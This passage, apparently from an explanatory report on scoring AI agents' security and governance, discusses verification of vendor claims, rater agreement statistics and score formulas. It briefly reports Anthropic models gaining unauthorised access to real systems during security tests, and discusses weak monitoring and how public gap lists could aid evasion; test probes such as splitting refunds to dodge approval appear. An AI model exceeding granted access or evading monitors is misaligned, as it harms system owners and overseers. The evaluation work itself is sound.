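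But a cap only limits how many points a false claim can earn. Detailed vendor documents can earn 2 points on each of the five defences, or 10 out of 15, and AIRQ treats 7 as adequate. An agent could therefore pass that threshold without anyone outside the vendor testing any of its controls.

The method isn't consistent on this point. In a later passage about the method's limits, Adversa AI writes that closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls "cannot score above 1", which would hold such an agent to 5 points out of 15. Adversa AI may mean "unverifiable" to cover only vague claims, but it doesn't explain there how this cap fits with the 2 points for vendor documents. If an agent has AIRQ ratings of 6 out of 10 for both exposure to attack and the damage an attacker could do, 10 points for defence would give it a final score of 7.40 and the label "Fortified Leader". With 5 points,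 it would score 5.06 and be labelled an "Exposed Giant".

The rule for conflicting sources is a bigger concern. Adversa AI ranks vendor documentation and official vulnerability registers above independent security labs. When two sources disagree, its pipeline uses the higher-ranked one and notes the discrepancy. A vendor's description of a sandbox would therefore prevail over a lab's demonstration of how to escape it, even though the lab has the better evidence. This problem is partly offset because a published attack can worsen the agent's exposure rating, and a register entry ranks as high as the vendor's own page. Even so, a rater checking self-reported answers should rank direct tests above the vendor's description of the same control.

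### What outsiders learn from private evidence

A reviewer who can see unpublished material may judge the same control differently. In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risks from its own models and includes an appendix on how it monitors their use inside the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version of one section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

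So a rater who saw only the public report would probably have scored the monitoring too high. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since people could use a public list of gaps in the monitoring to evade it. A reviewer could instead see the private material and confirm or lower the score without publishing the details.

The review still only checked one document against a fuller version of it. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

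METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed another section, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

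Outside review can also reflect well on a company's account. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers read the unredacted report and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. All of these reviews concern a developer's models, mostly within the company, so they don't verify any deployed agent's score. But they show why a rater should check each indicator separately. A reviewer can accept that the risk is low and still reject the claim that the monitoring works, and it's the monitoring claim that would enter a governance score.

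Sometimes a request for evidence is enough to expose an error. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as serious. If a questionnaire had asked Anthropic for the number of incidents on 31 July, the company could have answered "three" honestly and still been wrong.

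### Checking a random sample

Many published claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. So the rater has to rewrite each answer as a specific claim that could be proved false, and agree on the wording with the vendor, before testing it. The rater can then ask for a record or file that would exist only if the vendor were using the control. A policy document doesn't qualify, because a company can write one without following it.

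For the refund agent, the four indicators might become:

| Answer | Checkable fact | Artefact | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a sandbox | In release 4.2, the agent's code and browser can reach only the shop's order system | Network rules exported from the live system | Ask the agent to open an outside address |
| Human approves large refunds | No customer receives more than $100 for an order without a person's approval | A month of approvals and payments | Request $101, then two refunds of $60 for one order |
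| Logs every action | The log has an entry for every tool call, including blocked ones | One day's log and the payment provider's records | Compare the two lists |
| Outside test for prompt injection | A named firm tested this release with its tools connected | The full test report, sent by the firm | Repeat some of the attacks |

If the agent pays two $60 refunds for the same order without approval in one of these tests, the control exists but doesn't do what the answer implied. The rater should count the answer as false, because the agreed fact is false, and note the reason.

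Checking every answer this way would be expensive, so the rater can back-check a random sample, which means independently measuring those reported values again. For example, if 20 vendors each submit an agent with 20 self-reported "yes" answers, the rater can number all 400 answers and have a computer choose 40 at random. Vendors should know that some answers will be checked, which gives them a reason to be accurate, but not which ones. The selection should be random because picking suspicious answers would overstate the share of false answers, and letting vendors volunteer answers would understate it.

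The vendor should have a chance to respond before the rater marks an answer as false. The Department of Defense gives contractors 14 business days after a government assessment to rebut its findings or send further evidence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A response period protects vendors from a tester's mistakes, but it also gives them time to add a missing control. The rater should therefore ask for evidence that the control was in place when the vendor first answered.

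Suppose that 5 of the 40 answers turn out to be false. The estimated false-answer rate is 5/40, or 12.5%, which would mean about 50 false answers among the 400. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

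Here *p̂* is the share of false answers in the sample (0.125), *n* is the number checked (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 5.5% to 26.1%, or about 22 to 104 false answers. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many checks. With 20 false answers in a sample of 160, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from 8.2% to 18.5%. Even if all 40 answers proved true, the interval would still include false-answer rates of up to almost 9%.

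The formula assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. If all five false answers came from a single vendor that had copied an old form, the rater would have learned a lot about that vendor and less about the other 19. Sampling two answers from each vendor reduces this problem.

Raters won't be able to check some answers because the vendor refuses to provide the artefact. Dropping those answers would reward vendors for refusing. If the computer chose 46 answers, vendors blocked the checks on six, and five of the other 40 were false, the share of false answers in the sample could be from 5/46 (11%), if all six were true, to 11/46 (24%), if all six were false. The rater should report both figures.

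The false-answer rate describes the whole group of answers, so it can't show whether any one agent's score is right. At a rate of 12.5%, an agent with 40 self-reported points would have about 5 undeserved points on average. The refund agent's score, though, must be too high by 0, 10, 30 or 40 points, depending on whether the log, the sandbox, both or neither is missing. Without the log, the agent would score 50 and keep its C, so the rater can check that answer only if the random sample includes it. Without the sandbox, the agent would score 30 and lose the grade, so the rater should check the sandbox directly before issuing any score. That result should be left out of the 12.5% calculation unless the random sample also included it.

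## Measuring how far raters agree

Even if every answer behind the refund agent's 60 points is true, a second rater might have given it 45. A buyer who sees only one score can't tell how much of it reflects the agent and how much the rater. The best evidence on this problem comes from ESG ratings.

### How much ESG raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the environmental, social and governance ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was 0.53 for the environmental part, 0.42 for the social part and 0.30 for governance. Corporate governance covers matters such as boards and executive pay, so the governance figure doesn't predict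 how closely raters of AI agents would agree.

With correlations like these, a company in the top 10% of one agency's ratings can be below average in another's. The four agencies in *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) agreed even less, with a highest correlation of 0.504 and negative correlations between several pairs. The 0.99 figure for credit ratings is only a rough comparison, since Berg and colleagues calculated it by converting letter grades in a 1998 paper's data into numbers.

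The agencies disagree even about some plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, yet the agencies' scores on this point correlated at only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a corporate sustainability initiative, the correlation was 0.92. Raters of AI agents may also disagree on factual questions.

### Three sources of disagreement

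To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators that the agencies used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then estimated how much weight the agency gave to each category. These estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings, so they were accurate enough to use in analyzing the differences between agencies.

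Suppose two agencies both cover water. If Berg and colleagues apply the same weights to both and the results still differ, the agencies must have measured water differently. If only one agency covers lobbying, any difference this causes is one of scope. The remaining difference comes from the weights. The table gives each source's average share of the disagreement between ESG ratings, with an invented example of how it could change the refund agent's score.

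| Source | Share of ESG disagreement | What a second rater might do | Refund agent's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Test the sandbox and give it 1 instead of 3 | 40 |
| Scope | 38% | Add a privacy indicator worth 20%, on which the agent gets 0 | 48 |
| Weights | 6% | Give the four original indicators equal weight | 67 |

The boundary between measurement and scope depends on how broadly researchers draw the categories. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Berg and colleagues count this as a difference in measurement, but someone with narrower categories would call it a difference in scope. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. In an alternative calculation based on regression, scope was as important as measurement. Weights contributed little to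 the disagreement in either calculation.

The ESG evidence suggests that raters of agents would agree more if they settled what "runs in a sandbox" means and what evidence counts than if they settled the weights. Designers often argue about weights because they are the easiest part of a score to see and change. Weights can still matter for a particular agent, as the refund agent's move from 60 to 67 shows.

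### The rater effect

A rating agency's overall impression of a company can also affect the company's score in every category. Berg and colleagues call this a rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect. In the ESG data, the company and category being scored explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Also accounting for which agency had rated the company raised this to 62%. The extra 15 percentage points are the rater effect, meaning that an agency unusually generous to a company on water was also likely to be generous to it on labour practices.

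Berg and colleagues suggest two possible causes but couldn't establish which was responsible. Agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so that one person's opinion of a company affects all its scores. The other possible cause is a scoring rule. S&P Global told the researchers that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question unanswered, however well it performs. A company that ignores questionnaires would then score badly in many categories.

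Because of the rater effect, a well-written security page could earn the refund agent a generous mark for logging as well as for the sandbox. The four indicators would then provide less evidence than four independent ones, and adding more wouldn't fix this. A rating organisation can reduce the risk by having each rater score one indicator for all the agents instead of all the indicators for one agent.

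### Why more disclosure can bring more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that raters disagreed more about companies that published more. The study used ratings from three agencies for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings for the same year. Disagreement averaged 12.32 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An increase in disclosure of one standard deviation went with 1.41 points more disagreement, a rise of about 11%.

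Their explanation is that raters treat missing information in similar ways. Raters tend to give a company a bad mark if it says nothing about an important issue, but they assume it is average if nobody in its industry reports on that issue. Once a company publishes its injury rate, for example, each rater has to decide whether the rate is good. Raters may also choose different figures from a longer report. When the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages, one agency raised its environmental rating, another lowered it and a third left it unchanged.

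Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In a later summary of their work, Christensen and colleagues report that agencies disagree more about outcomes, such as the percentage of women a company employs, than about efforts, such as whether it has a diversity policy. Outcomes need more interpretation. Disagreement also rose after countries or stock exchanges made disclosure mandatory, which makes it less likely that controversial companies chose to publish more. But many of the affected companies came from a few countries, and Christensen and colleagues advise caution about this test.

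The evidence on governance is harder to reconcile with Christensen and colleagues' account. More disclosure about governance did little to increase disagreement, which they attribute to a shared view of what good governance looks like. If raters shared such a view, we would expect them to agree more on governance than on other ratings, but Berg and colleagues found that they agreed least on governance.

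The result may also partly reflect how Christensen and colleagues measured disagreement. They put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 but didn't adjust for how widely each agency spread its scores. Thomson Reuters' ratings had a standard deviation of 24.5 points, and Sustainalytics' only 9.8. If both agencies considered a company two standard deviations better than average, Thomson Reuters would place it 49 points above its own average and Sustainalytics about 20. The method would count this as a large disagreement even though both agencies rated the company equally well relative to their own averages and spreads. This could help explain why Christensen and colleagues found more disagreement about companies with very high or very low ratings than about those in the middle. It is unclear whether the difference in spread also inflates the effect of disclosure.

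In *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?*, Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for US companies, with agencies disagreeing less about those that chose to issue an ESG report. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (*Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?*, 2022), they add that the link was stronger when an outside firm had vouched for the report, but that agencies disagreed more when the report's tone was more positive. Because reporting was voluntary, the companies that reported may have been easier to rate in the first place. In *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review of 51 studies, the same four researchers conclude that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on its characteristics and the institutions around it.

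Agent raters should expect a similar problem. They will easily agree on the 23 agents in the AI Agent Index for which nobody could find information on third-party testing. If vendors start publishing test reports, raters will have to judge whether the tests were sound, and agreement may fall even as the scores become more informative.

### What agreement can and cannot prove

Ratings can have value even when raters disagree. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of an ESG score but argues that the rest is useful. The researchers predicted one agency's ratings from those of up to seven others, which should filter out the errors peculiar to that agency. After this correction, the link between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled.

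However, the correction keeps whatever the agencies have in common, including any shared mistakes. If all of them relied on the same misleading company report, the correction would treat the resulting error as part of the "signal". Stock returns are also a poor test of whether a company treats its workers well, so the result shows that the ratings contain some financial information but doesn't show that they measure ESG performance accurately.

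Two raters who had copied the defence contractor MORSECORP's false self-score would have agreed perfectly, and raters can agree on a false agent score in the same way. When two raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them must be wrong, so an agreement study is good for exposing problems, but high agreement rules out only some of them.

### Running an agreement study

By running an agreement study in two stages, the organiser can separate disagreements over how to interpret the same evidence from disagreements that arise because raters found different evidence.

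In the first stage, two raters score the same 30 agents from identical folders of evidence. The folders hold dated copies of the documents, so both raters read the same text even if a vendor changes a page in the meantime. Neither rater can see the other's marks, and each records the passage that led to each mark. The organiser calculates agreement before the raters discuss anything.

In the second stage, raters receive only the names and versions of the agents and gather the evidence themselves. The organiser should use new raters or new agents, because people who remember the folders will know what to look for. If agreement is high in the first stage and low in the second, the raters need better instructions on where to search. If agreement is low in the first stage, the indicator definitions need revising.

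Raters who helped write the definitions can agree more often than outsiders would, because they may share unwritten assumptions about borderline cases. The study's organiser should therefore include at least one rater who has only the published instructions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much AI developers disclose about their models. Two team members independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items, up from 85.2% in 2023. They then discussed the other 138. The AI Agent Index had a much lower discrepancy rate, 2.7% compared with 10.6%, but its additional annotators reviewed existing entries, which is an easier test than scoring without seeing them.

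The Transparency Index also shows why agreement on fixed evidence isn't enough. The two scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. When the team sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators each. Not all of these changes would have affected a score, but the evidence was unsettled on more indicators than the scorers disagreed on.

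### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two raters check 30 agents for third-party testing. Each marks three as tested, and two of the agents they mark are the same.

| | Rater B: tested | Rater B: not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: tested | 2 | 1 |
| Rater A: not tested | 1 | 26 |

The raters agree on 28 of the 30 agents, or 93%. But most of this agreement concerns agents for which neither found anything. If they had picked their three agents at random, they would still have agreed on 82% of them on average. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters improved on chance:

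$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement (0.933) and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would say "tested" by chance for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the agents and "not tested" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.933 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

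If the raters marked none of the same agents as tested, they would still agree on 24 of the 30 agents, or 80%, but kappa would be −0.11. A vendor or rater could advertise this result as "80% agreement."

Kappa also has weaknesses. With so few tested agents, one agent can change it substantially. If the raters had agreed on only one tested agent, kappa would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.26. Kappa also depends on how common the feature is. If each rater had marked 15 agents as tested, 14 of them the same, they would still have agreed on 28 of 30 agents, but kappa would have been 0.87. Raters should therefore publish the full table of marks for each indicator alongside kappa.

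### Krippendorff's alpha and its thresholds

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have marked every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, with missing marks, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. On the refund agent's scale from 0 to 3, one common version squares the differences, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The formula compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

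$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the third-party testing example, the raters disagree on 2 of 30 agents, so *D*ₒ is 0.067. To find *D*ₑ, we pool all 60 marks, of which 6 are "tested" and 54 are "not tested". Two marks drawn at random from the pool would differ 18.3% of the time, so *D*ₑ is 0.183. Alpha is 1 − 0.067 / 0.183, or about 0.64.

According to the usual thresholds, which Berg and colleagues take from Krippendorff, alpha should preferably be above 0.8, and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha for the two raters with 93% agreement is just below that minimum, and the six ESG agencies' alpha of 0.55 is well below it.

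Other scales are more lenient. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported a kappa of 0.67 for its first edition and called this "substantial" agreement, following a widely used set of labels. With two raters and a yes-or-no question, alpha and kappa are usually almost equal, so this result would barely pass Krippendorff's minimum. All these thresholds are conventions. An insurer that refuses cover below 70 points also needs to know how often a second rater would move an agent across that cutoff.

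Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness between raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve AI models graded essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. If raters of agents differed this much, a vendor's chance of passing a cut-off would depend heavily on which rater it got.

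### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a rare case of a panel of human experts grading AI safety. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, which together contain 37 indicators. The reviewers worked from shared evidence, as in the first stage of an agreement study. The institute collected this evidence from public sources and a survey that five companies answered. Each reviewer could decide how much each indicator mattered within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

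The institute published the average grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate alpha or tell whether a C in a domain means every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half a D. This matters for companies near a grade boundary, such as OpenAI, whose overall score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. If four reviewers had graded each domain, and one had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C in a single domain, its score would have risen to 2.31.

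Companies that did well in one domain mostly did well in the others. If we convert the published letter grades into numbers, the average correlation between two domains is 0.85. Some companies may take safety more seriously across the board, but a rater effect would produce the same pattern. So would differences in how much the companies publish, because most of the domains depend heavily on disclosure.

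Current Harms, which includes results from outside safety benchmarks, has an average correlation of 0.72 with the other five domains, while those five average 0.92 among themselves. We would expect this if impressions or disclosure were making the other grades more alike, but nine companies are too few to be confident. The reviewers gave both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, which is evidence against a very strong rater effect.

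The survey may also link the domains. The five companies that replied had the five highest overall scores. Replying is itself an indicator, and the answers served as evidence in several domains, so a company that ignored the survey could lose points more than once. Safer companies may also be more willing to answer. The advantage of replying can't be decisive, because Z.ai replied and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

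The institute could test for a rater effect with the grades it already holds by checking whether reviewers who graded a company more generously than their peers in one domain also did so in other domains. If it published the grades without the reviewers' names, outsiders could run the same test, though with only seven reviewers, some might be easy to identify.

### Automated raters

An automated rater may give consistent scores across repeated runs, but those runs aren't independent opinions, because they all use the same model and instructions. If the model takes "we are committed to sandboxing" to mean that a sandbox exists, it will probably do so every time.

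Changing something that shouldn't affect scores can expose errors that reruns miss. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests AI judges this way by reversing the numbers on a scale but keeping the definitions of the levels. A judge that followed the definitions would give equivalent scores both ways. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after the reversal was no higher than on an ordinary rerun, and no judge was fully immune to the change.

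Using several AI models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions. Had their errors been independent, this would have been expected to happen less than once. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

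$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

More capable models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the items, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Findings differ on how much it helps to choose models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated across providers as within one, whereas *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data,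 reports an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

A more independent panel can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different providers. None of these experiments involved scoring an agent's governance, so the exact figures won't apply to governance scores. A rater who uses several models still needs to measure how often the models make the same mistake.

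AI judges may also show a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that they tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them. The evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* first found signs of a halo effect at or above the human range, but in a stricter comparison it found no credible excess over human raters. A simple precaution is to have the model judge one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests.

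Finding errors that all the models share requires answers from outside the pipeline. People could score a random sample of agents blind, gathering their own evidence and testing the controls where possible. For the refund agent, a person could test whether the sandbox blocks outside addresses by trying to open one from inside it, whereas the nine models only read the same security page.

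## Testing the formula, the weights and the treatment of missing answers

Two raters can agree on every value for the refund agent and still publish different scores. The same four values gave 60, 67 or 86 points, depending on the weights and on how the rater treated the missing answer. Anyone can test how these choices affect the score without access to the agent, provided the rater publishes the formula. The tester enters extreme values, changes one value at a time, and checks whether the score moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount.

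### What raises an AIRQ score

AIRQ is a good formula to practise on because Adversa AI publishes all of it and rounds the inputs so that readers can reproduce each score by hand. The current version is 2.2.

$$\text{score} = B \times \frac{A \times D/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

*A* is the attack surface, or how easily an attacker can compromise the agent, from 1 to 10. *B* is the blast radius, or the damage a compromised agent can do, also from 1 to 10. *D* is the total for defence controls, from 0 to 15. When *D* is 7, which Adversa AI treats as adequate, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the score equals *B*.

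An agent with an attack surface of 6, 7 points for defence and a blast radius of 3 scores 3, which Adversa AI labels "High Risk". If only the blast radius changes, to 8, the agent can do more damage, but its score rises to 8 and its label becomes "Minimal Risk". In the same table, the label for a blast radius of 8 is "Critical Risk".

Adversa AI says the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when defence matches exposure. Its *Agent Rankings* adds that the score penalises "underdeveloped capability" as well as unprotected exposure. On this reading, an agent that can pay refunds and edit orders should score higher than an equally well-defended one that can only draft replies, provided both are well defended, because it is more useful. This is reasonable to measure, and the formula roughly measures it.

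The labels don't fit that meaning, though. Adversa AI describes two reference products for its scales. One is a code-completion tool with no shell, file writing or web access, which Adversa AI considers close to minimum risk. If we give this tool 1 for attack surface, 1 for blast radius and, generously, all 15 defence points, it scores 1.19 and gets the label "Critical Risk". The other product is an agent with full access to a computer, many known vulnerabilities and no defences. With 10 for attack surface, 10 for blast radius and 0 for defence, it scores 3.33 and gets the milder label "High Risk".

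Adversa AI calls the labels a recommended reading aid and tells users to weigh the evidence behind them. But a purchasing department could easily write a rule that accepts only "Minimal Risk" agents. No agent with a blast radius below 3.4 can reach that band, however strong its defences are, so the rule would exclude the agents that can do the least damage. "Supports high risk appetite" would be a more accurate label for scores of 6 and above.

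### How far one judgement moves the score

For an agent with an attack surface of 6 and a blast radius of 6, each extra defence point adds 0.47 to the score. The middle bands are one point wide, so a one-point difference in a single judgement moves the score by nearly half a band. Suppose one rater finds the agent's approval step easy to bypass and gives it 1, while another considers it meaningful and gives it 2. If that raises the defence total from 6 to 7, the score rises from 5.53 to 6.00, and the agent goes from "Low Risk" to "Minimal Risk" and from an "Exposed Giant" to a "Fortified Leader". For an agent with an attack surface and a blast radius of 9, each extra defence point adds 0.83.

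Adversa AI accepts that two raters may reach different base scores. It also asks a reviewer to write a note on any agent whose defence total is within 0.3 of the boundary at 7. Because defence totals are whole numbers, this rule covers only agents with exactly 7 points and misses those with 6. The note can't change the score.

The attack surface has much less influence, even though Adversa AI rates ten factors to calculate it. Suppose researchers publish a serious vulnerability in an agent's tool execution, the first one known. Adversa AI would raise its rating for that factor from, say, 3 to 5. The factor has a weight of 15%, so the attack surface would rise from 6 to 6.6. With a blast radius of 6 and 5 defence points, the score would fall from 5.06 to 5.02. With 10 defence points, it would rise from 7.40 to 7.46, because above 7 defence points the formula gives a higher score for more exposure.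 A rater might also take away defence points if the flaw defeated a control, but buyers can't rely on a serious vulnerability to lower the score by itself.

### When strong marks hide a weak one

Most composite scores use an arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. A geometric mean, like the one in the ProofAgent Index, can rank the same agents in the opposite order.

| Agent's four values | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest value |
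|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |
| 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The standard guide to such choices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) mainly for people who rank countries. It points out that weights in either kind of mean set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, although designers usually think of them as measures of importance. In the refund agent's score, the sandbox has a weight of 30% and logging has 10%. A rater may have chosen those weights only to show that sandboxes matter more, but in the formula, full marks for logging make up for losing a third of the marks for the sandbox.

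With a geometric mean, high scores compensate less for a very low one. An agent that scores 10 on one of four equally weighted indicators and 100 on the others gets 77.5 with an arithmetic mean but about 56 with a geometric mean. Improving the low score also raises the geometric mean more. For the first agent in the table, going from 10 to 20 adds 2.5 points to the arithmetic mean and nearly 10 to the geometric mean.

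The handbook also describes a ranking method without such exchanges. It compares agents in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one does better. The method ignores how large the differences are, so the agent with 90, 90, 90 and 10 would beat the one with four 65s by three indicators to one. Its 10 would count no more heavily against it than a 64.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance benchmark for AI systems that control robots, and its design shows how hard it is to avoid this problem with an average. One of its principles is that negative events should be "penalized, not averaged away", but its total is an equally weighted average of four scores, covering authorisation, recovery from failure, safety after upgrades and accountability. In the paper's worked example, a kitchen robot opens a cabinet that it needs permission to open,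 and scores 0.58 for authorisation. If it had perfect scores on the other three, its total would be 0.90.

### Minimum requirements

A minimum requirement, or gate, prevents a strength in one area from making up for a failure in another. If the minimum is 50 on every indicator, the agent with a 10 fails and the agent with four 65s passes. AgentAudit's cap and the ProofAgent Index's hard blocks work on the same principle.

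Neelou and colleagues recommend a gate of this kind, advising purchasing departments to require "documented and tested sandboxing" for agents that use tools. AIRQ's own formula has no such gate, because it adds the scores for the five kinds of defence together. An agent with 2 points each for input filters, action limits and monitoring, 1 for output filters and 0 for isolation scores 7. Its defences would count as adequate under the formula, even though the agent runs with the user's full privileges.

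Gates also have drawbacks. A small difference can decide whether an agent passes. If the threshold is 50, an agent with 49 fails and one with 51 passes, even if a second rater would have reversed the two values. Adding gates also makes it more likely that a sound agent will fail. If each of ten gates wrongly fails a sound agent 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 40% of sound agents will fail at least one. And a buyer can't use a gate to determine which of the passing agents is better.

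A rater can limit these drawbacks by using only a few gates, for failures that no other strength could offset, and by testing the gated controls directly. The rater can then rank the agents that pass by their average score. For the refund agent, human approval of large refunds is a good candidate for a gate, because even thorough logging won't get the money back.

### What to do with a blank

Suppose a rater asks eight yes-or-no questions about an agent and finds three positive answers and no information on the other five. The agent scores 3 out of 8, or 38%, if the rater counts blanks as zero, and 3 out of 3, or 100%, if the rater drops them. A competitor with six confirmed "yes" answers and two confirmed "no" answers scores 75% either way, so the rule for blanks decides which agent ranks higher. This example is close to typical, since products in the AI Agent Index averaged 4.5 blanks in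 their eight safety fields.

Dropping the blanks amounts to assuming that the missing answers would have been like the ones the rater found. Whether this is reasonable depends on why they are missing. The OECD handbook distinguishes three cases, which look like this for agents:

- The blanks have nothing to do with safety, for example because a web page was offline.
- The blanks depend on something else the rater knows. Small vendors may publish less, for instance, but small vendors that leave a question blank are no less safe than those that answer it.
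- The blanks depend on the missing answer itself, as when a vendor leaves out a test because its agent failed.

No statistical test can detect the last case, according to the handbook, and most methods for filling gaps assume it doesn't apply. This case seems the most likely for missing test results, because a vendor with a good result has a strong incentive to publish it. Blanks about security measures are harder to interpret, since vendors may have good reasons to keep those measures secret.

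Counting blanks as zero is the cautious choice for a buyer, but it presents missing information as a finding. Filling each blank with the average for similar agents gives an evasive vendor an average mark. The handbook recommends filling the gaps several times with different plausible values and reporting how much the result varies. Suppose the rater investigates similar blanks at other vendors and finds that 40% of them should have been "yes". Our agent's expected score is then 5 out of 8, or 63%, but its actual score could still be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

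A rater can also refuse to score an agent when too many answers are missing. According to *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025), the index, which ranks 139 economies, includes an economy only if at least 66% of the data is available for each half of the index. Under the same rule, an agent would need six answers out of eight, and most products in the AI Agent Index would probably go unrated. Vendors could then avoid a bad score by publishing nothing, unless buyers treat "not rated" as a reason to reject the product or investigate it.

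Qin and colleagues recommend reporting coverage with the score, and keeping "we couldn't test this" separate from "it failed". Our agent's result would be "3 yes, 0 no, 5 unknown". This takes little more space than a percentage, and a buyer can apply either rule to it.

AIRQ gives an agent 0 for a defence if there is no evidence that the defence exists, but it doesn't penalise the agent's attack surface if nobody has published research on attacking it. An obscure agent therefore loses points for its defences but looks better on attack surface. Neelou and colleagues warn readers to take a clean record as a sign that the agent is unexamined rather than safe.

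### Recalculating the ranking many times

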